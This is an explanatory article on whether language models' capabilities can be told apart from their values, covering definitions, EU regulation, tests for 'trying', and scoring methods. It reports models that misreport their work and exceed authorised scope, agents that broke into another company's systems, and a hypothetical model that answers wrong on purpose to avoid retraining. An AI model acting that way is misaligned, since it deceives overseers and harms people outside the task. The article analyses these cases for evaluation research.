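# Whether values and capabilities can be separated in language models

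## What is meant by a model's capabilities and its values?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The people who build, test and regulate these models usually distinguish what a model can do from how it tends to behave when it has several options. Developers call what it can do, such as writing working code or translating a contract, its "capabilities". They use "values", "propensities" or "alignment" (the degree to which a system acts as people intend) for how it tends to behave, such as whether it admits a mistake or asks before deleting a file. Whether these terms refer to two different things in a language model is disputed, and the question affects how people test, train and regulate models.

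### An example: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with little human help, because of its conduct. It had been due out in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes giving an inaccurate account of what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping to the limits users set, to the point of using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

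GPT-6.1 Astra also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop short of finishing a hard task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it remains difficult to keep a model inside its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had to balance persistence against restraint, and both of these are tendencies, not abilities. Persistence looks like ability because a model that keeps going gets more tasks done, but a model that is lazy and not merely stuck could finish the task and doesn't.

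Ability and conduct also don't seem to change together consistently from one model to the next. OpenAI built a test that sets a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. It did so after its agents (models that act through tools over many steps) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the version before the shelved one, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was also more capable, scoring 72.6% against 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Overreach therefore fell as ability rose, but in the next update restraint got worse even though ability rose again.

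Individual scores of this kind need care. The 0% comes from OpenAI's own test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The two tests seem to measure the same trait, but they rank the models in opposite orders. OpenAI eventually released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. According to its safety report, quoted in Zvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit "known obstacles" when reporting its work.

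### How developers make a language model

A language model is built around a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually follows more likely. The network learns the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry to the extent that they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. It learns patterns of conduct in the same way, since the text includes the words of patient teachers and of swindlers, and a good predictor has to be able to continue both.

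A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies. They also collect ratings of alternative replies, from people or from other models, and adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. They set it tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test, and reward success. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. Some of this work aims directly at conduct. For example, the alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has a section headed "Alignment Values Training".

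Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers do a good deal of it during post-training, but outsiders can do it too. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model with public weights on its own discharge letters.

Two features of this procedure cast doubt on whether values can be separated from abilities. All the stages ordinarily adjust the same weights, so a network has no separate part for values unless training happens to produce one. A single stage can also change both ability and conduct. For example, rewarding a model for passing programming tests may teach it to program, but may also teach it to pass the tests by any means that works. However, the stages do roughly divide the work, with pretraining supplying most of the knowledge and post-training most of the manner. People who think of a model's values as a thin, replaceable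 layer added late in training are relying on that division. The training experiments discussed later test how far it holds.

### The terms

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, complain that scientists and policy-makers use capability, propensity, skill, value and ability interchangeably, and that they confuse all of these with performance, which is what a model happened to do on a test. If a model gets 60% on a set of mathematics problems, 60% is its performance on those problems. That score does not show whether the model fails on large numbers or on long chains of steps, or whether it knew the answers and gave them in the wrong format.

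A model's capability is what it would reliably succeed at if its output were aimed at the task. Capability explains performance, and it shows in how well the model does as the task gets harder. A propensity, or tendency, is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and how that likelihood changes with incentives, framing and pressure. A model with a low propensity to give out bomb-making instructions would rarely do so even when the context strongly invites it, though it may know how to make a bomb.

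Capabilities and values are both dispositions, because attributing either to a model is a claim about what would happen under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition in the same sense, since an unbroken glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Some writers use the word more narrowly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do and gives "dispositions" as another name for the tendencies alone. Here the word also covers capabilities, as it does for Voudouris and colleagues.

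A value is something that a model consistently favours across many situations. If a model asks before it deletes files, that is a propensity. If it also asks before it spends money or writes to strangers, and stays out of systems that belong to other people, it begins to make sense to say that it values people's control over their own affairs. An observer infers the value from these choices without claiming that the model feels anything. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues similarly treat traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as consistent patterns of behaviour, to avoid describing models too much as if they were people.

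Finally, a skill is a learned capability used with judgement across varied cases. Editing an essay takes judgement because the editor has to decide what to leave alone, while multiplying two numbers takes very little. Skill is the most troublesome of these terms because judgement often includes a view of what matters, which closely resembles a value.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's propensities help determine how well it performs as well as how safe it is, and that a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Persistence in the Astra models is a good example. A model with too little persistence abandons the task, and one with too much ignores the limits on the task.

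### Two lists in European regulation

The distinction already appears in official documents such as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI") can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. This chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its chairs, independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote in a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had drafted it assuming about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it.

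An appendix lists sources of "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU market or society as a whole. Fourteen are "model capabilities", such as offensive cyber capabilities, long-horizon planning and the automation of AI research. Ten are "model propensities", defined as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". These include misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias and power-seeking. Deception appears in both lists, as a capability to deceive and as a tendency to use capabilities in order to deceive. The distinction is useful here because a model could have the ability without the tendency, and a regulator would want to know about each.

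Two other entries fit less well. The drafters list the tendency to "hallucinate" as a propensity. To hallucinate, or confabulate, is to state falsehoods fluently as if they were facts. Suppose someone asks a model for the birth date of an obscure poet and it confidently gives a wrong one. Its ignorance is a limit on capability, but that doesn't explain its confidence, since it could have said it didn't know. Either it could not detect its ignorance, which is a further inability, or it could, but its training had favoured guessing over admitting ignorance. Only the latter is a tendency in the sense defined above. The Georgetown research centre CSET nonetheless uses hallucination as its example of a propensity in its summary of the Code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card covers hallucinations in their own chapter, separate from the alignment chapter and the assessment of dangerous capabilities.

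The other doubtful entry among the propensities is "lack of performance reliability", which is harder to defend. If a model gets a certain kind of sum right seven times in ten, we would naturally say that its capability for such sums is limited. The entry would make sense for failures caused by something like laziness, but the drafters do not limit it to those.

Whether a trait is listed as a capability or a propensity matters little within the Code itself, because providers have to consider both lists when they look for risks. The distinction would matter more to an engineer, who would address ignorance with more knowledge or better tools, and a habit of guessing by changing what training rewards. The AI Act does treat the two categories differently. Its definition of systemic risk refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so capability determines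 which models face the extra duties. Propensities matter only afterwards, when a provider works out what could go wrong.

### Four senses of "separable"

People who debate whether values and capabilities can be separated are often arguing about different claims, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

- Separable in concept: one can say what a model's capability is without mentioning its values, and the reverse. The claim holds if one can coherently describe two models that match in everything they can do and differ in what they favour, and it fails for any trait that nobody can define without bringing in both.
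- Separable in measurement: a test can score one without the other leaking into the result. The claim holds if the score stays put when only the other property changes, and it fails if every workable test responds to both.
- Separable in training: developers can change one and leave the other as it was. The claim holds if further training shifts a model's conduct at no cost to its abilities (or its abilities with no effect on its conduct), and it fails if changes in one regularly drag the other along.
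- Separable inside the network: different parts of the network carry the two. The claim holds if researchers can alter some part and change only conduct, or only ability, and it fails if the same parts turn out to serve both.

Whether two properties are different concepts, whether they can be measured separately, and whether one can be changed without the other are separate questions. A child's height and weight are different concepts and are easy to measure separately, but nobody can feed a child so that only the height increases. Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "conceptually independent", but this leaves open whether anyone can train a model's values without affecting its abilities.

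Five traits are especially hard to classify as capabilities or values. Helpfulness requires both the ability to work out what somebody needs and a tendency to provide it. Refusal judgement, or knowing when to decline a request, depends on telling dangerous questions from harmless ones that resemble them, and on how much risk to accept for the sake of being useful. An ignorant model can say false things in good faith, so a count of false statements measures knowledge as well as honesty. Calibration, the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right, might reflect self-knowledge or a manner of speaking. A model that writes an excellent essay on a moral dilemma may still act badly in one, so it is unclear what moral reasoning is evidence of.

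Whether values and capabilities can be separated matters most to people who do not train models. If training can set values separately from abilities, a hospital or a government agency can adapt a capable model's behaviour to its own needs, and anyone with worse intentions can do the same. If the training that gives a model its abilities also fixes its values, only those who train it can readily set them, and everyone else has to accept the values that come with the abilities they want. The question also affects testing. The French AI-safety centre CeSIA suggests in its textbook that at very high levels of capability, tests of propensity might become the main means of preventing catastrophe. Those tests would have to distinguish what a model tends to do from what it is able to do.

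## How can "cannot" be told from "will not"?

Suppose someone asks a language model for a program that breaks into a bank's server, and the model replies that it can't help. It may not know how to write the program, it may know how but have learned to refuse, or it may have misread a clumsy request. A test that counts working programs records a zero in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, testers need a definition of capability that doesn't treat every failure as an inability, and a way to apply it.

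Philosophers worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed, because people also fail at things they can do. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin borrow from that work in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and most of their paper explains what trying could mean for a computer program.

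### Success when aiming at the task

They build up to their definition with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Testing him on a single vase shows little, since he could guess correctly. Similarly, a program that picks words at random could print a correct proof without being able to do mathematics. Kevin may also fail in a badly lit room without losing his ability. A language model's performance also depends heavily on the conditions of the test, including the prompt. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers raises its scores on many tasks, although the model itself has not changed.

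This suggests that a model can do a task if it reliably does so under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe that most people who build and test models already think this way. They use "model" to mean the network alone, identified by its design and weights. Everything else counts as background, including the wording of the prompt and the procedure that picks words from the network's scores.

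Reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by wear when the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. Its scores dropped when researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts failed.

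So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. A model tries to do X, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

### The test for trying

Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The sum is right, but the answer is no evidence that the model can add. To show why, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input in two ways. A relevant change alters the question, and an irrelevant change alters only its wording. The output counts as aimed at the task if relevant changes alter it and irrelevant changes do not.

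Suppose a model is asked for 34 + 23 but instructed to answer 57 regardless. If testers replace 23 with 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model that is following the instruction will still answer 57. They can confirm that it is repeating the number it was told to give by changing the 57 in the instruction to 61 and seeing whether it answers 61. Now suppose the instruction had been to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happened to pick 57. Writing "plus" for the plus sign should make no difference to a model that adds, but this one will probably give a different number.

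An output can pass this test and still be wrong. A model that answers 58 to 23 + 34, and 59 to 24 + 34, is trying to add and failing. The evaluation protocol that Harding and Sharadin recommend relies on this:

1. Decide what counts as success at X, and write many questions that call for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions and put every question to the model under each.
3. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, to every output, and throw away the outputs that were not aimed at X.
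4. Look at the outputs that remain. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it can do X. If there is no such set, it cannot.

The third step deals with refusals. A model that declines to attack a bank's server will probably decline to attack a hospital's in much the same words. Because its reply doesn't change with the question, it fails the test of whether the model is trying and is not counted.

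Harding and Sharadin use the same idea to explain what safety training does. Models trained on human ratings produce hate speech in far fewer situations than models without this training. They argue that the training leaves most capabilities intact and makes the model less likely to try. They point out that it changes the weights little compared with pretraining, that a little further fine-tuning undoes it, and that suitable prompts bypass it. They suggest reporting a model's propensity to try as a separate figure. Their evidence comes from chat models from around 2023, and the training experiments discussed later test whether the explanation holds more generally.

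A third possibility is that something outside the model blocks the behaviour. If a perfect filter stopped every harmful reply before the user saw it, the model could still produce hate speech even though the model and filter together could not. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box, which is still fragile. They add that shaking the box hard enough can break the glass, which is why testers should examine the model as well as the product.

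### Where the test gives out

The test has trouble with deliberate mistakes. The model that always answers one too high may have learned addition badly, or it may add correctly and then add one more because it has picked up the idea that doing well on arithmetic tests leads to retraining. In both cases the model gives the same outputs and passes the test for trying. A tester following the protocol would therefore keep the wrong answers and conclude that the model can't add, even in the second case, where it can. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone never settles what best explains an output, and they expect that testers will sometimes have to look inside the network.

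Another difficulty is that the outputs discarded as "not trying" include both refusals and confused answers, and only the refusals are cases of "will not". Testers often show a model a few solved examples before the real question, and Harding and Sharadin describe this as getting the model to try the right task. But a model that needed the examples was confused about what the tester wanted, not unwilling, and that is closer to an inability.

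If a model refuses under every prompt that anyone can devise, there are no outputs left to judge under the protocol. Philosophers know this problem from the example of a patient in a coma, who would move his arm if he tried but is unable to try. We would ordinarily say that he can't move it. Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment that gives this answer by requiring that some action by which the model would succeed be open to it. They measure how open an action is by how likely the model is to produce text that carries it out. But this makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, which is a tendency.

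The definition may also allow too wide a range of conditions. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* (Vetter, 2019) discusses the older view that having an ability means being disposed to do something when one tries. One of Vetter's counterexamples is a fine poet who sits at her desk for days and writes nothing, then finds that a poem comes to her while she is washing the dishes. Trying doesn't work for her, yet she can obviously write poems. Harding and Sharadin's version seems to handle this case, because it requires only that her efforts succeed under some set of conditions, which could include washing the dishes.

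Another of Vetter's examples raises a problem for the same leniency. She can't jump three metres high, but she could with a trampoline. For a language model, a prompt that contains a textbook chapter on the method it needs might play the same role. Harding and Sharadin rule out prompts in which the model merely repeats what the user has told it, because the model isn't then aiming at the task. But a model that applies the chapter to a new problem is aiming at the task. At some point between a clearly worded question and a course of lessons, the tester stops drawing out an ability and starts supplying one, and the definition doesn't fix that point. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they also treat an ability that appears after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the old model had it.

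### Does capability presuppose a value?

Defining capability as success when aiming at something may seem to build a value into the definition. Harding and Sharadin reply that it doesn't matter whether the condition really counts as "trying", and they leave open whether models are agents at all.

I think the reply is right about most of the definition. → 

A pocket calculator passes the test for trying, because its answer depends on which keys someone presses and not on how hard they press them, but nobody thinks a calculator has values. A model can try to do something in a single output, whereas a value has to show across many situations. Two models could be equally good at addition when they try and differ in how often they try. Ability is therefore separate from the tendency to try, except under the amendment for a model that never tries.

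When testers decide what counts as success, their decision reflects somebody's interests. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, define a capability as a disposition whose realisation is, or once was, of interest to some organism or group. On this definition, a brain tumour has capabilities if the patient has enemies who want him dead, and a killer's lack of conscience is a capability from the point of view of a drug cartel. They answer the objection that the definition isn't morally neutral by saying it requires only that someone has a stake in the outcome, whether or not the outcome is good. With language models, the people around the model have that stake. Calling something an "offensive cyber capability" reflects what attackers and defenders care about, and implies nothing about what the model favours.

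### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, by asking what makes a behaviour more or less likely. Their comparison is with a wine glass. To measure its fragility, one keeps the properties of the glass constant, varies the force of the blow, and records how the chance of breaking changes. They write this chance as

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, such as the glass breaking or the model giving a correct answer. π (pi) stands for the features of the situation that affect the behaviour, such as the force of the blow or the length of a sum. θ (theta) stands for the properties of the glass or the model itself, which nobody observes directly. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability of the behaviour, given the situation and the system. To measure a disposition, we keep the system the same, vary π, and chart how p changes.

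The formula is the same for capabilities and propensities, and only the features in π differ. A capability is a disposition that varies with what Voudouris and colleagues call task demands. For arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying the sum involves. A propensity is a disposition that varies with incentives. For a harmful request, these might be whether the user offers a moral justification, whether the user seems vulnerable, and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation. Because of this difference, Voudouris and colleagues call the two families conceptually independent.

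When a model's answers to addition problems are always one too high, testers can vary the incentives in the prompt while keeping the problems the same. If the errors vanish when nothing in the prompt hints at retraining, the model could add all along. If the errors persist whatever the prompt suggests, and get worse as the numbers get longer, the model probably can't add, though it might be responding to an incentive that nobody thought to vary.

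The approach also helps somewhat with the model that never tries. Voudouris and colleagues propose testing it on harmless tasks with the same structure as the dangerous one and extrapolating from the results, much as engineers estimate the breaking strength of a material without breaking it. They acknowledge that the main scientific difficulty is finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks share.

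A harder problem is that some features are both demands and incentives. The length of a task is a demand because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. It is also an incentive to stop early, if the model has the tendency to laziness that OpenAI reported in its Astra models. A success rate that falls as tasks get longer could reflect either. Ambiguity is similar. If a user asks an agent to "tidy up the project folder", the agent has to infer which files matter, which makes the job harder. The vagueness also lets the agent choose whichever reading involves the least work, or delete things without asking. Voudouris and colleagues concede that there may be more than two kinds of disposition, and they list ambiguity, time to deliberate and the availability of tools among the features that may define the others.

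It may be better to sort the effects of a feature than the features themselves. Harding and Sharadin's idea of aim makes this possible. If coincidental successes don't count, then for any situation and model

p(success) = p(aim) × p(success | aim)

A model that abandons half of its long tasks and gets 80% of the rest right scores 40%, the same as a model that finishes every task and gets 40% right. A feature of a task acts as an incentive to the extent that it changes how often the model aims at the task, and as a demand to the extent that it changes how often the model succeeds when it does. Ambiguity can change both rates. How often a model aims at the task doesn't depend only on its tendencies, because a model that misunderstands a request won't aim at what the user wanted. The next section takes up the statistical problem of estimating both rates from test scores.

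The choice of v matters as much as the choice of π. Voudouris and colleagues use honesty under pressure to illustrate how to measure a propensity, but the behaviour they propose to record is whether the model gives "disallowed procedural advice". A model that accurately explains how to pick a lock is being honest, even if its developer forbids the advice, and so is a model that says it knows how but won't explain. A model that pretends not to know is being dishonest, yet it gives no advice. The resulting curve would show how well the model follows its developer's rules, not how honest it is. The example is deliberately simple and a better choice of v would fix it, but it shows how easily a test of one trait turns into a test of another, even in a paper about that mistake.

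### Can a model tend to do what it cannot do?

People can often do things they have no tendency to do. Vetter, for example, says she may be able to steal something but is not disposed to, since she is no kleptomaniac. Whether there can be a tendency without the ability depends on how we describe the behaviour. Vetter points out that many verbs, such as "hit" and "prove", apply only when the action succeeds. So a model can't have a tendency to prove theorems that are beyond its ability, though it may well have a tendency to attempt them and produce bad proofs.

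"Deceive" is a verb of this kind, because a person who sees through a lie has not been deceived. A model that lies clumsily tends to attempt deception but has little ability to deceive. A tester who counts only the people it fooled will find little or no deception, and may then be surprised by a later version with the same tendency and a better command of language. Counting attempts would give an earlier warning. Voudouris and colleagues describe propensities as what a system is "disposed to attempt", and their claim of independence is most plausible on that reading.

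Even an attempt takes some ability. By Harding and Sharadin's test, an output is aimed at deceiving someone only if it changes when the relevant facts change, including what the listener already believes. A model that can't keep track of the listener's beliefs may say false things, but it isn't trying to deceive anyone. So a model can tend to attempt something it can't succeed at, but only if it can recognise when to attempt it.

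Some philosophers doubt that abilities are dispositions. Vetter rejects the proposal that having an ability means being disposed to do something well whenever one does it at all. On that proposal, even a person with a paralysed arm would count as able to raise it, because anyone who raises an arm has succeeded in raising it. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) suggest that every dispositional account will fail because abilities and dispositions differ in principle. Mayr and Vetter write in *Adaptive abilities* that abilities, unlike mere tendencies, seem to put the agent in control.

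Both accounts leave out control, which probably matters little to a tester. If a model reliably writes working attack programs whenever its output is aimed at doing so, that is reason enough for concern, whoever or whatever controls the output. The omission matters more for the meaning of "will not". Saying that a person will not do something usually implies that he could have done it and chose not to. On either account, saying this of a model means only that it has the ability and is unlikely to use it in situations like this one.

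## Can tests score ability and tendency separately?

A test score depends on both how often a model tries to do a task and how often it succeeds when it tries, so the total alone can't separate the two rates. The pattern of successes across different questions, which psychologists have long used to score people's exams, may provide more information.

### The curve for an ability

Their method, item response theory, puts test-takers and questions on the same scale. Each test-taker has an ability, θ (theta), and each question has a difficulty, b. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

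P = σ(a(θ − b))

σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the gap is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The number a sets how sharply the probability changes as ability passes the difficulty. With a = 1, an ability two units above the difficulty gives 0.88, and two units below gives 0.12.

Statisticians estimate a test-taker's ability by finding the value of θ that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable. A score of 60% on hard questions therefore gives a higher ability estimate than 60% on easy ones. Traditionally, question difficulties are estimated from the answers of many test-takers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues follow a newer practice, in which a language model rates each question's difficulty against a written rubric, so that one model's result doesn't depend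 on which other models took the test.

### The curve for a tendency

On the ability curve, a higher θ never lowers the chance of success. Many tendencies don't work like that, because too much can be as wrong as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best. A reckless model goes for the $500, and a slightly overcautious one takes the $10.

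Here θ stands for risk aversion, with higher values meaning more caution. The question has two limits instead of one difficulty: a lower limit l of −3 and an upper limit u of 1. A model is likely to answer correctly if its risk aversion lies between them, in what Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call the ideal band. Their starting point is to multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

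This product never quite reaches 1, and it peaks lower when the band is narrow, which is the wrong result. Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red does. The first question has a narrower band, but a model that doesn't care about colour gets both right. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the slopes steeper for narrow bands and rescale the curve to peak at 1:

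P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

In this formula, r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. For the risk question with a = 1, r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65. At the upper limit, θ = 1, the first factor is almost 1, the second is exactly 0.5, and the denominator is 0.93, so P is 0.54. The table compares this curve with an ordinary ability curve that has a difficulty of −3 and no upper limit.

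| Risk aversion θ | Two-sided curve | One-sided curve |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

### Who decides what is too much?

As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1, a′ shrinks to a, and the two-sided formula becomes the ability curve. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove this and present the ability curve as a special case of their formula. On this account, an ability is a trait that a model can't have too much of for a given task.

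That might suggest the difference between ability and tendency lies with the tester and not in the model, because whoever marks the answers decides how much of a trait is too much. The $30 gamble is the right answer only because the tester rewards average winnings. If a tester cared only about never walking away empty-handed, the certain $10 would be correct, and the chance of success would keep rising with risk aversion, as it does with skill at arithmetic. Marking can also reverse the curve for an ability. If a tester wants models to know as little as possible about nerve agents, the chance of "success" keeps falling as knowledge of chemistry rises.

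This objection seems right about where the limits fall, but it leaves out a difference in how the traits behave. A model can have an ability and not use it. One that can add ten-digit numbers can still add two-digit ones, and it can get a sum wrong on purpose when a user asks it to play a small child. Surplus ability rarely gets in the way of a model that is aiming at what the tester wants, but surplus risk aversion does, because a risk-averse model picks the safer option without being asked. A tester can't see this difference from the shape of a curve alone and would have to check whether the model can set the trait aside when the task calls for it.

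### Fitting the curve to real models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their method on twelve models, most of them with public weights, and on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). They wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions for each tendency. In one question, a red car does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue car 14.9 and a yellow car 21.2, and a model without a colour preference should pick the yellow one. The questions are deliberately easy. Almost any model can tell that 21.2 is the largest number, so a wrong answer probably reflects a preference. In effect, a model that aims for the right answer succeeds close to 100% of the time, so the score shows how often it aims for that answer.

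GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, set the ideal bands by judging, for each level on a scale from −3 to +3, whether a model with that much of the tendency would still choose the unbiased option. The estimates of each model's tendency therefore depend on how well GPT-4.1 made these judgments.

To test whether the method could detect a change in tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave each model a series of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question). For risk, the prompts ranged from an "absolute and unconditional" preference for certainty, through no preference, to an equally absolute preference for the biggest possible prize. In most cases the measured tendency closely followed the instruction, with a correlation of 0.9 or more.

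However, following such a prompt is itself an ability. Qwen 3-4B-T, a small reasoning model, scored 3.64 for risk aversion when its prompt told it to prefer risk strongly, and 3.63 when its prompt told it to avoid risk absolutely. It probably failed to follow the first prompt, rather than coming to prefer certainty because of it. Llama 3.2, another small model, remained slightly prudent even when told to answer beyond its knowledge as boldly as possible. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can't tell whether it lacked the ability to follow the prompt or resisted it. The experiment uses easy questions to avoid confusing inability with unwillingness, but the same problem arises with its prompts.

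Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also asked whether tendencies help to predict success on harder tests. They used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model had to hold back on those to do well. GPT-4.1 rated how much each question required each of 18 abilities. The researchers trained a statistical program on these ratings to predict which questions a given model would get right, then trained it again with the ideal bands added.

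They report the accuracy of the predictions as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program averaged roughly 0.67 to 0.69 using abilities alone, and adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised this by about 0.02. The predictions got worse when they replaced each band with its midpoint. A midpoint of 0 can mean either that a question requires strict neutrality or that the tendency doesn't affect success on it, and only the width of the band distinguishes these.

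The gain is small, given that the test was chosen because this tendency should matter. Results on six ordinary benchmarks, including the LSAT and SAT, were mixed. When the program had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the bands added 0.0015, and chance alone would produce a gain at least that large 38% of the time (p = 0.38). When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, they added 0.019, a gain that chance would produce much less often (p = 0.0068). This may be because the ability ratings are enough to identify a familiar benchmark, and so how hard it is, which doesn't help with a new one.

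Even the second result is weaker evidence for tendencies than it looks. The bands describe the questions rather than the model, so they may improve the predictions by capturing some kind of difficulty that the 18 ability ratings miss. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks where a model acts through tools, but they have not yet tested this.

### Do safety tests measure capability?

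Another approach is to give many models the same tests and see which scores rise together. If a safety test ranks models in the same order as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, it may be measuring much the same thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this with dozens of models that are now several generations old. It combined scores on twelve capability tests into one general capability score for each model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in those test scores among chat models. It then compared how models ranked on that score and on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other. In every row below, higher safety-test scores mean safer behaviour.

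| Test | What it records | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts that bypass safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
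| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a bigger model and presents the higher scores as progress on safety.

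The tests at the top of the table mostly score whether an answer is correct or well liked, while several lower down record what a model does when it has a choice. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes both kinds of question. Its score correlates with capability at 0.77 when a passage gives enough information to answer, but at −0.37 when the passage leaves the answer open and the model should say so instead of falling back on a stereotype. Ren and colleagues nonetheless advise against relying on a distinction between knowledge and propensity without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments about what a test measures had so often turned out wrong.

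A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test measures values, since random scores would also have a low correlation. A strong negative correlation doesn't show independence either. Sycophancy was correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability tests were with one another, but negatively. Comparing models also can't show that capability causes a trait to change. Larger models usually come from richer developers, who may do more safety training, so a trait could rise with capability across models without depending on it in any single one. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA isn't necessarily dishonest, because a model can repeat a misconception that it believes. MASK, a later benchmark covered under honesty, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

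More recently, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks labelled with the same capability consistently ranked models alike, but those labelled with the same safety concept did not. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the safety tests are badly made, because a concept such as safety may cover several traits that vary independently. Either way, a developer or regulator can infer little from a good score on one safety test about how the model will score on another.

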